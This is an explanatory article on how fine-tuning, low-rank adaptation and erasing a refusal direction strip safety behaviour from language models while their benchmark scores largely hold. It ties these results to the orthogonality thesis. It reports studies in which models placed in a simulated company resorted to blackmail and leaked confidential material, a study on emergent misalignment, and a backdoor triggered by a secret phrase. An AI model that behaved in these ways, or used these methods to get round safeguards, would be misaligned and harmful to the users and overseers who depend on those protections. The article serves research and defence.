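# Removing a language model's values by fine-tuning while its reasoning stays intact: the evidence and what it shows

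## What does it mean to strip a model of its values, and what argument rests on it?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that offer these models as assistants also train them to be helpful, tell the truth and decline requests that would hurt somebody. This trained behaviour can be easy to remove. Suppose an assistant declines to help a user defraud an elderly relative. If someone with a copy of the model briefly retrains it on a small set of examples chosen to undo that habit, it may help with the fraud and still score about as well on a mathematics test as it did before.

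People often describe a model as stripped of its values when fine-tuning has removed them but left its reasoning intact. Such models worry safety engineers. They also bear on an older philosophical question, whether a mind could reason very well and care nothing about right and wrong, because they seem to be modest examples of such a mind.

### How training puts the behaviour in

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pre-training, a network learns to predict a very large amount of text, and so picks up languages, facts, programming and much of how people argue. Post-training turns it into a helpful assistant with values the developer has chosen, by showing it good answers and rewarding the answers that human raters or other models prefer. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers do this during post-training,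 and anyone else with a copy of the model can do it afterwards.

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Activations are the numbers the model computes at each layer for a particular input. At a given layer and word, they form a list of several thousand numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a line through that space or the space of weights, and a subspace is the span of several directions.

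Networks often represent a concept along a direction, and researchers commonly look for that direction by averaging. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, averaged a model's activations on moral texts and on neutral texts separately, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction along which the model represents moral content. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how alike they are, and is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Ablation means removing part of a network, such as a direction or a set of weights, to see what changes.

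Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a block of weights with *d* rows and *d* columns, LoRA trains one matrix of *d* rows and *r* columns and another of *r* rows and *d* columns, and adds their product to the block. If *r* is much smaller than *d*, LoRA trains far fewer numbers (2*dr*) than full fine-tuning (*d*²), which reduces the computing resources needed. The addition can change the block's output along at most *r* directions. If such a limited change is enough to reverse a behaviour, the reversal did not require rebuilding the network.

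Capability is the best a model can do at a task. Researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions in mathematics, programming, general knowledge or reasoning, scored by the share the model answers correctly. When researchers claim that a model's reasoning survived some change, they usually mean that its scores moved very little on the benchmarks they chose to run. Skills that no benchmark covers could get worse without anyone noticing.

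### Three things called "values"

In this literature, "values" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. Refusal is when the model declines a request, usually because the request is harmful. Moral judgement is the model's assessment of whether something is right or wrong, whether or not it acts on that assessment. A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. The one that matters here is a broad disposition to act well, including when nobody has asked for anything harmful and no ethical question has come up.

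If a user asks an assistant for a program that secretly forwards a spouse's messages and the assistant declines, that is refusal. If the user asks whether reading a spouse's messages in secret is wrong and the assistant answers that it usually is, that is moral judgement. The disposition shows in how the assistant behaves in other work, such as telling customers the truth about their refunds when it handles a shop's email. A retrained copy might lose only refusal, so that it writes the program but still calls the spying wrong and deals honestly with the customers.

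Something close to this happens in real models. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at two positions in the prompt, using three open chat models with seven or eight billion weights each. At the last word of the user's request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the prompt, after the formatting markers that follow the request, they grouped mainly by whether the model went on to refuse. Harmless requests that the models wrongly refused still grouped with the other harmless ones at the last word of the request.

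The same researchers then tested whether the two directions have different effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, so the correct reply for a harmless request was "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction flipped that reply, but pushing them along the refusal direction generally did not. They also fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance. The models began to accept harmful requests outside the training set, while the internal measure of harmfulness hardly changed.

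Spotting a harmful request is a narrower skill than telling right from wrong. Reblitz-Richardson tested the broader skill on OLMo-3, a seven-billion-weight model from the research institute Ai2. Ablating the refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 0.25 to 0.00 and left moral judgement nearly unchanged (0.73 against 0.75). The result needs some caution because the model refused only a quarter of the requests to begin with, which left little refusal to remove, and because the paper is a single-author preprint whose main causal test covers only this model.

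Moral knowledge and refusal may be separable because training builds them at different times. Reblitz-Richardson used the intermediate versions of OLMo-3 that Ai2 publishes to follow the moral subspace as it formed. During pre-training it reached a cosine of 0.999 with its fully trained form, and post-training then rotated it once, by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had only a faint forerunner in the pre-trained model, with a cosine of 0.155. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the finding about the moral subspace. It reports that directions for moral foundations, the basic moral concerns (such as care and loyalty) that some psychologists distinguish, emerge in pre-training and that post-training rewires them selectively. If both accounts are right, undoing a little post-training should remove refusal and leave the moral knowledge.

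A model's disposition can fail while its judgement stays sound, even if nobody has tampered with it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2025 experiment in which Lynch and colleagues placed models from several developers in a simulated company, with harmless business goals and the freedom to send email on their own. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential material to competitors. The same models score well on ordinary tests of safety and judgement, and the misconduct appeared only when they had autonomy and conflicting goals.

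Fine-tuning can also shift a model's disposition as a whole. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers. Average harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures reflect the models' worst behaviour, because the researchers counted only the most harmful of ten responses to each prompt. The retrained models also rated themselves as far more harmful than the originals did. A model that correctly places itself nearer to "evil" than to "good" has presumably kept the ordinary meaning of those words, but rating oneself is a different task from judging a hard case.

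### The argument from stripping

The philosophical background is the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He describes intelligence and final goals, meaning goals an agent pursues for their own sake, as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. For example, a superintelligent machine's only final goal might be to count grains of sand.

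Bostrom's thesis depends on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He compares the thesis with David Hume's view that belief cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but he does not rest it on Hume. Even if moral facts exist, and fully grasping them would compel an agent to act on them, an agent might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. He allows some minor exceptions, since a very simple system may have no room for complicated motives. He adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility, not how easy it would be to give a powerful system a chosen goal.

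*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* cites people whose high intelligence did little to shape their ethics. Critics reply that such cases are weak evidence about minds far more intelligent than ours. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, asks whether an agent 100,000 times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would not eventually realize that some things are not worth doing. Thought experiments cannot easily settle the dispute, since each side finds its own imagined agent plausible. Stripped models seem to offer a different kind of evidence.

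1. Fine-tuning or ablation can remove a language model's values.
2. The model's reasoning survives the removal.
3. So values and reasoning are separate things in the model.
4. So better reasoning does not by itself bring better values.

Whether line 1 is true depends on which of the three senses of "values" it uses. Disposition is the sense closest to Bostrom's final goals. A chatbot that has merely stopped refusing has not acquired a goal of its own and serves whatever goal the user brings. Whether line 2 is true depends on the choice of benchmarks. Line 3 relies on the logic of dissociation, which treats damage that impairs one ability and spares another as evidence that the two are distinct. That inference has well-known gaps.

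The step to line 4 is the boldest, because it goes from what happens when someone alters a finished model to what happens as models grow more capable. Values might usually develop along with better reasoning even if they are easy to remove afterwards. Heylighen (2026) believes something like this is happening, and writes in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that as language models improve at reasoning, they also seem to improve at moral reasoning. His evidence concerns how models handle moral dilemmas, so it is about their judgement. Someone defending line 4 can accept all of it and reply that disposition is a separate matter, as the simulated company suggests. The remaining disagreement is about whether better moral judgement tends to produce better conduct.

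The argument also supports a narrower claim than the orthogonality thesis, since a stripped model shows at most that one level of ability, well short of superintelligence, can go with one altered set of values. But it also bears on practice, which Bostrom's footnote leaves open. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* distinguishes the bare thesis from a strong form, which says that building a superintelligence with a bizarre goal would involve no special difficulty. A commenter on the LessWrong post *emergent morality in ai weakens the orthogonality thesis* suggests that orthogonality may hold for some possible design and fail for nearly all actual ones. In the commenter's example, developers who train an agent to play the game Minecraft usually fail if they reward it only for winning, while those who also reward exploring and gathering resources get an agent that wins more. When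 agents are built this way, some goals go with competence better than others. If stripping takes little effort, that would be evidence that trained language models are fairly tolerant of a change of goal. It would leave open whether anyone could have trained an equally capable model with bad values from the start.

### Three readings of a stripped model

If lines 1 and 2 hold, at least three accounts of how the network works could explain them, and these accounts differ on whether line 3 holds.

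One account treats moral thinking as a separate faculty, with moral judgement and good conduct depending on weights or directions that little else uses. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* gives this some support, since intervening on the moral directions it identified changed moral behaviour in predictable ways. But the same interventions also changed related psychological traits, which counts against the idea that these directions are reserved for morals.

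On another account, a model's values are an adjustable setting. The model uses one set of abilities to understand people, foresee consequences and make plans, and post-training determines what it uses them for, much as the same navigation software can plan a route to any address. Stripping the model of its values then changes what it uses those abilities for, not the abilities themselves. Reblitz-Richardson's refusal direction looks like such a setting, because post-training adds it late and it occupies a part of the activations that otherwise varies very little.

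The third account is that values and reasoning are entangled, and Heylighen gives the fullest argument for it. He points out that there are 10^2000 possible 500-word answers using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, far more than any system could check. A reasoner therefore needs a way to judge what is relevant before it starts, and he argues that values do this in living things. Language models learn values and reasoning together from human writing. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost never continue with "OK", because people almost never write that. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

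This argument has a weak point. Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences of any kind, and the preferences that direct a search (for what is accurate, or useful to the user) need not be moral ones. A model could lose its concern for victims and keep its sense of what matters in a proof. He also treats ordinary refusal as a guardrail that developers teach the model in addition to the values it absorbs from text, and he accepts that people can get around guardrails. The loss of refusal alone would therefore not count against his argument.

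The accounts make different predictions about what happens when somebody really does remove a model's values, as the table sets out.

| Reading | Moral judgement afterwards | Other abilities afterwards | Putting the values back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate faculty | Lost or badly damaged, together with good conduct | Intact, even on hard tasks | Slow, because training must rebuild the lost machinery |
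| Adjustable setting | Intact: the model can call an act wrong and carry it out | Intact, and available for harmful ends | Quick, with little training |
| Entangled | Damaged in step with how thorough the removal was | Damaged too, most of all where a task turns on seeing what matters | Should bring back some lost ability as well |

In an early test of the last column, Vaugrante and colleagues retrained their misaligned models on the same 800 trivia questions, this time with correct answers. Harmfulness in the largest model fell from 0.80 to 0.18, close to its starting level, which is roughly what one would expect from an adjustable setting. In the two smaller models, harmfulness stayed well above its starting level, even though their stated intentions and self-ratings improved.

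Other outcomes will be harder to interpret. If a model keeps its moral judgement and loses only refusal, the adjustable setting explains the result well, but someone who thinks values and reasoning are entangled can answer that the procedure never touched the values. The result also doesn't rule out a separate faculty, which could survive whole but lose its influence on what the model does. Different accounts may also be right about different senses of "values". Refusal could be a setting while moral judgement shares its machinery with the rest of the model's understanding of people, in which case even a perfect experiment on refusal would leave the question about judgement open.

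## How little fine-tuning does it take to remove refusals?

Refusal is easier to study than moral judgement or disposition, because a researcher can send a model a list of harmful requests and count how many it answers. In October 2023, three groups published such counts for models they had fine-tuned to stop refusing, and all three found that very little training was enough. AI developers have since replaced those models several times, but later research took up the questions these experiments raised.

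### The experiments of 2023

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied two chat models. Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3.5 Turbo private, but customers could pay to fine-tune a copy on examples they uploaded. The researchers tested both models on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that the developers' usage policies prohibited. GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. Only an answer that fully carried out the request could score 5, so garbled replies did not count.

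Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. Llama's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to about 80% with 50 or 100. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had become generally compliant and were not just repeating memorized answers. GPT-4's scoring also seems sound. Four of the researchers rated 400 answers, and when they sorted them into harmful and harmless, their agreement with GPT-4 was 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

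Another of their experiments used ten examples that contained nothing harmful and only taught the model to put obedience first. The harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0% to as much as 72.1% for Llama. The models presumably learned something closer to "do as you are told" than to "do harm", since the examples gave them no wrongdoing to imitate.

*Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested how widely the result holds by training eight open-weight chat models from five organizations, each with 7 or 13 billion weights, on 100 harmful examples. The training took about an hour on one graphics processor. Meta had used about 100,000 examples to make the two Llama models in the group safe. The models were tested on questions from categories absent from the training data. They gave prohibited answers to between 0% and 25.5% of the questions before the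 training and between 98.0% and 99.5% after it. The training was entirely in English, yet the larger Llama model then answered 98.5% of the same questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French, up from about 19% in each, so the change cannot be limited to a few English phrases.

Fine-tuning can also remove refusals from large models. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used the low-rank method on a model with 70 billion weights, the most capable open-weight model at its release. They needed one graphics processor and less than $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions (95%), and the fine-tuned one refused 5 (0.6%). When they added 103 questions about copyright, a topic their training data did not cover, the refusal rate rose only to 1.9%. They did not release the model or the data.

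All three groups also checked whether the models had kept their abilities. Lermen and colleagues ran two multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a short passage. The 70-billion-weight model's score rose from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag. Yang and colleagues ran six benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, reading, common sense and languages other than English. Each model's average score changed by between −1.0 and +2.6 points, but seven of the eight models lost 0.4 to 3.0 points in mathematics.

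Qi and colleagues found a clearer loss of ability. On MT-Bench, which rates a model's conversation from 1 to 10, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.00 before fine-tuning and 7.46 after training on 100 harmful examples, while a version trained to obey scored 6.62. Results on a set of legal tasks were mixed. The model trained on harmful examples got worse at some yes-or-no questions (from 70.9% to 59.8% on one about causation) and better at writing out the right case citation (from 3.8% to 7.5%). How much ability seemed to survive therefore depended on which tasks the researchers tested.

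### Harmless data also weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the same two models on ordinary data, as a business might. They used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday questions and tasks with helpful answers. After one pass through Alpaca, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect on both. The models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests.

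The researchers suggest two possible causes. The model may forget some of its earlier training as it learns something new, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that training only for helpfulness makes the model less harmless. Either way, training a model to answer everyday questions can weaken its refusals without anyone meaning to change its values. This makes it harder to interpret the deliberate experiments as reversing a model's ethics, since they too may only be weakening a habit of refusing.

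Fine-tuning on Alpaca also lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's MT-Bench score to 6.68. It reduced the model's ability more than 100 harmful examples did, but removed much less of its refusal behavior. If refusal depended on general competence, the model that lost more refusal should also have lost more competence. The comparison is rough, because Alpaca's answers are probably worse than those OpenAI trained the model on, and Qi and colleagues expected some decline for that reason.

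### Why the first few words matter

The next year, several of the same researchers proposed an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). They argued that post-training mostly changes the opening of an answer. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on everything before it. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to the 330 harmful requests.

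The opening of an answer strongly influences the rest, even in a model with no safety training. The pre-trained version of Llama-2-7B had a harmfulness rate of 68.6%, which fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, a Google model of similar size, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary text, people who begin by declining rarely go on to help, and a model can learn that pattern from pre-training alone. Post-training can therefore make a model look safe just by making it likely to begin with a refusal.

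The arithmetic is simple. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of a compliant opening multiplied by the probability of a harmful continuation, given that opening:

P(harmful answer) = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation | compliant opening)

Suppose a pre-trained model starts to comply with 80% of harmful requests and, once it has started, finishes the harmful answer 90% of the time. It then gives a harmful answer to 72% of these requests. Suppose post-training cuts the 80% to 1% but leaves the 90% unchanged. The model now gives a harmful answer to only 0.9% of harmful requests and would pass most safety tests, but restoring the 1% to 80% would bring the rate of harmful answers back to 72%.

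These numbers are invented, but real models behave somewhat like this. Qi, Panda and colleagues measured how much chat models' predictions differed from those of their pre-trained versions at each token of a set of harmful answers. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. When the researchers supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' harmfulness rate rose from near zero to more than 50%.

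Standard training methods would tend to produce this pattern. People who write example answers for a model almost never write one that starts helping with a crime and then stops to refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful continuation for training to penalize.

The same account explains why fine-tuning works so quickly. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the training answers more likely, and the error at each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. If a safe model gives a compliant opening token a probability of 0.01 and a later token 0.9, the errors are about 4.6 and 0.1. The first updates therefore mainly change the opening, where post-training put the refusal. When Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its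 harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Harmless data may have the same effect more weakly, since nearly every ordinary training answer opens by helping.

Even when a model's refusals are shallow, it can represent an answer as harmful and keep writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that as a model writes further into a harmful answer, its activations separate harmful from harmless content more and more clearly, at least when the researchers read them at the markers that introduce the assistant's turn. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning for compliance left a model's internal measure of harmfulness almost unchanged.

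### Newer models

Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, repeated this kind of experiment on more recent open-weight models, including reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer. He fine-tuned three ordinary chat models and their three reasoning counterparts on data that was mostly harmless, with a small share of harmful examples. The table gives the share of 323 harmful requests that each model refused.

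| Model | Ordinary version, before | Ordinary version, after | Reasoning version, before | Reasoning version, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 99.4% | 24.6% | 81.2% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 98.4% | 24.9% | 45.4% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights | 80.5% | 50.8% | 39.3% | 28.8% |

Refusals fell in every model. The reasoning versions refused less often to begin with, so their refusal rates had less room to fall. Refusals did not disappear in either group as they had in 2023, but this is weak evidence that newer models are more resistant to fine-tuning, because Halloran used a different training mix and a different test.

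Halloran's results cast more doubt on the claim that ability survives. Scores on seven benchmarks fell by an average of 13.4%. The largest losses were on a test of following exact instructions, where the ordinary Llama model dropped from 79.9 to 30.9. The fine-tuned models also introduced many more factual errors when summarizing conversations. When Halloran instead disabled refusal in the same models by deleting a single direction, scores fell by an average of only 2.2%, which suggests that much of the damage came from the fine-tuning itself rather than the loss of refusal.

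### Trying to make refusals last

If refusal is fragile because it is shallow, deepening it should help. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. This training cut the rate of harmful output from 42.1% to 2.8% when the model was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer. Its general helpfulness hardly changed. Its refusals also weakened less under fine-tuning on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke them, though often less completely than before.

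*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that the effect of standard training on unsafe answers still faded after the opening. Training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly over the whole answer, and it made the models harder to push into harmful answers by supplying the first words. The earlier experiment is a reason to doubt that this protection would hold against someone who retrains the weights.

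Another approach is to restrict the fine-tuning. Qi, Panda and colleagues added a penalty that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens of a response close to the original ones. Training on harmful examples then raised Llama's harmfulness rate to only 4.6%, against 88.9% without the penalty, and the models still learned ordinary tasks about as well. This is good evidence that refusal is only a few tokens deep, since protecting the opening alone preserved most of the behaviour. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can insist on the penalty, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

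Mixing safety examples into a customer's data only partly preserves refusals. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues added 100 examples of refusal to their 100 harmful ones, the harmfulness rate of the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original model's 1.8%. Testing the finished model can also miss harmful behavior. They trained another version that gave harmful answers to only 4.2% of the ordinary test requests, but to 63.3% of the same requests when these contained a secret phrase.

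Other defences try to filter harmful changes out of the weights after fine-tuning. *Safe LoRA* (2024) keeps only the part of the update compatible with the model's earlier safety training. On a purely harmful dataset, ordinary fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score to 4.66 out of 5, but with the filter the score stayed close to the original. Scores on a summarizing task were almost as good as without the filter. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on this approach in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, then removed the part of the update along the main directions of the earlier safety training. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical skill, which fell faster than when they removed randomly chosen directions. If that holds generally, a filter cannot remove the harm without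 also removing some of what the model learned.

Refusals are hardest to protect in open-weight models, because the person trying to remove them controls everything about the training. Researchers have tried to build models that resist harmful fine-tuning or lose their abilities under it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that these safeguards improve safety at first but leave harmful knowledge from pre-training in place, where someone can reach it without any fine-tuning. It is also hard to tell which defence works best, because earlier studies used different attacks and measures, making their results hard to compare or reproduce. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, was created to address this.

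The most durable protection so far is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered some material relevant to biological weapons out of the pre-training data. The models still scored poorly on tests of that knowledge after up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to teach it, whereas six steps were enough to undo the refusals of Llama-2-7B-Chat. These figures come from different models and kinds of training, so their ratio means little, but the contrast fits the idea that post-training adds a thin layer over what pre-training taught. Filtering does not strengthen refusal, though, so a filtered model that has stopped refusing will still help with any harmful task it knows how to do.

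### What counting refusals leaves out

These experiments show that a little fine-tuning can remove refusals, in dozens of cases and by several methods. They mainly measured how models respond to harmful requests. The three groups that published in 2023 did not test whether their fine-tuned models could still tell right acts from wrong ones, or how the models behaved in ordinary work when no request was harmful.

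Of these studies, Yang and colleagues came closest to measuring disposition, by testing how much hateful language a model produces about social groups. In the larger Llama model, the amount rose thirtyfold. The increase could mean that the model became hostile or just that it stopped refusing to continue hateful passages, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

A few published answers hint that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals without removing its moral judgement. When asked how to manipulate a partner into staying, the model that Lermen and colleagues had fine-tuned wrote that manipulation is "a complex and often unethical practice" and then explained how to do it. One of the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo models gave instructions for a cyberattack and added that such attacks are illegal and unethical. But these disclaimers could be stock phrases left over from earlier training,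 and a handful of samples cannot show whether the models would still judge unfamiliar cases correctly.

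## Does a single direction control refusal?

Fine-tuning changes many weights at once, so it reveals little about how a network comes to refuse. A sharper test is to change one thing inside the network and see whether refusal changes too. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran this test on 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They concluded that a single direction in each model's activations controls refusal.

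### Finding the direction

The researchers gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations just before it answered. They then subtracted the average activation for the harmless instructions from the average for the harmful ones. The result, which they call the refusal direction, points from the harmless average to the harmful one. The procedure uses no examples of harmful answers, so a model that gives such answers afterwards must already have been able to write them.

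They then erased the direction from the model's activations and counted how many of 100 new harmful requests the model still refused. They also added the direction to the activations for 100 harmless requests and counted how many of those it refused.

Erasing the direction tests whether it is necessary for refusal, and adding it tests whether it is sufficient. Neither test is enough alone. If erasing the direction stops refusal, the model may have lost something more general, such as its grasp of what the user is asking. If adding the direction produces refusal, the change may have put the model into an odd state in which it declines everything, although it normally refuses through some other mechanism. A direction that passes both tests is probably part of how the model normally refuses.

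Calling the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal is a weaker claim than it may seem. The direction is sufficient only while the rest of the network is working, and other things may be necessary too. The researchers also picked each model's direction from a set of candidates by how well it did on these same two tests, using a small, separate set of requests. This does not inflate the final figures, since the final requests were new, but it means the researchers searched for a direction that would work. They describe the paper as an "existence proof" that such a direction can be found.

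### What erasing a direction removes

Let **x** be an activation and **r** the refusal direction, scaled to have length 1. The dot product **x**·**r** multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results, which measures how far **x** extends along **r**. To erase the direction, subtract that much of it:

**x**′ = **x** − (**x**·**r**) **r**

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but an invented example with two is enough to show the effect. Suppose the activations average (7, 6) on harmful requests and (4, 2) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives **r** = (0.6, 0.8).

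- The harmful average extends 7 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 9 along **r**. Subtracting 9**r**, or (5.4, 7.2), leaves (1.6, −1.2).
- The harmless average extends 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4 along **r**. Subtracting 4**r**, or (2.4, 3.2), also leaves (1.6, −1.2).

The two averages now coincide, so later layers process them identically. Erasing **r** doesn't change anything at right angles to it. For example, a harmless request on a different subject might have activations of (5, 0). Its component along **r** is 3, and erasing that leaves (3.2, −2.4), which still differs from the two averages. The difference in subject therefore remains, although the difference between harmful and harmless is gone. In a model with thousands of coordinates, erasing one direction can leave nearly everything else in place.

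The other test adds (3, 4) to the harmless average. This gives (7, 6), so the rest of the network receives an activation typical of a harmful request even though the request is harmless.

### Refusal rates and benchmark scores

The 13 models refused nearly all the harmful requests before the researchers removed the direction, and far fewer afterward. In Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, the refusal rate fell from 95% to 1%. The researchers detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot". This method would count a useless answer as compliance, so they also had a separate safety model classify the answers. It rated 97% of them safe before the change and 15% after. Fine-tuning the same Llama model on 243 harmful examples instead reduced the refusal rate to 0% and the share of answers rated safe to 8%, so removing one direction did almost as much as fine-tuning.

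Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, a Gemma model replied that it could not provide them because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Arditi and colleagues got less uniform results when they tested six of the models on a second set of 159 harmful requests. Before the change, none of the six carried out more than 9.5% of the requests. Afterwards, the three Qwen models carried out between 78% and 84%, but the three Llama 2 models carried out only 22.6%, 6.9% and 4.4%. The Llama models were running with Meta's default instructions, which tell the model not to produce harmful or unethical content. Without those instructions, their rates rose to between 61% and 80%. Qwen models given the same instructions continued to comply.

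The researchers could not explain the difference. Llama 2 may have another way of refusing, triggered by an explicit instruction, that doesn't depend on the erased direction. But the test counts only answers that carry out the request, so a vague or evasive answer would be scored the same as a refusal.

The researchers ran six benchmarks to check what else had changed. The table gives scores before and after the change for five of the models on three of the benchmarks.

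| Model | MMLU (academic knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
| Yi, 34 billion | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 56.8 → 54.8 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |

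Scores on benchmarks other than TruthfulQA fell by less than 1% on average. The smaller Qwen model was the clearest exception, losing 6.3 points in mathematics. TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points.

The researchers point out that TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the kinds of questions models refuse. When they asked Llama 3 why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original model corrected the premise, while the altered one suggested reasons a government might have for hiding the truth. Contradicting a user is a bit like declining a request, so the direction may partly control the model's readiness to do either.

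### Where zero lies

In the worked example, erasing the direction sets every activation's extent along **r** to 0, but the harmless requests were at 4. Zero is therefore not the normal level for a harmless request, and the network's activations may never have had that value in training.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that refusal depends on distance from a reference point, which need not be zero. A function of this kind, with a constant offset, is called affine. Their correction erases the direction and then restores the level typical of harmless requests. If **m** is the harmless average:

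**x**′ = **x** − (**x**·**r**) **r** + (**m**·**r**) **r**

In the example, the harmful average first moves to (1.6, −1.2). Adding back 4**r** moves it to (4, 2), the harmless average. Adding the full difference, (3, 4), would then make the model refuse.

The offset mattered most in a model from the RWKV family, which processes text with a running memory instead of the attention mechanism of most language models. After plain erasure, the model answered a harmful request with a jumble of numbers and fragments. With the offset, it wrote a coherent answer. So the jumble came from the erasure method, and the model could lose refusal without losing language.

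Marshall and colleagues tested ten models and got more consistent, but still imperfect, control than with earlier methods. Even in a Llama 3 model where the correction worked well, they had to push somewhat past the two averages to make refusal depend almost entirely on their setting. They suggest that the directions may be flawed or that erasure leaves something behind. Their account changes where "no refusal" lies but still uses one direction per model.

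### One direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenge the claim that there is only one refusal direction. They searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging. They adjusted a direction step by step until erasing it made the model answer harmful requests and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and they penalized changes to the model's ordinary answers.

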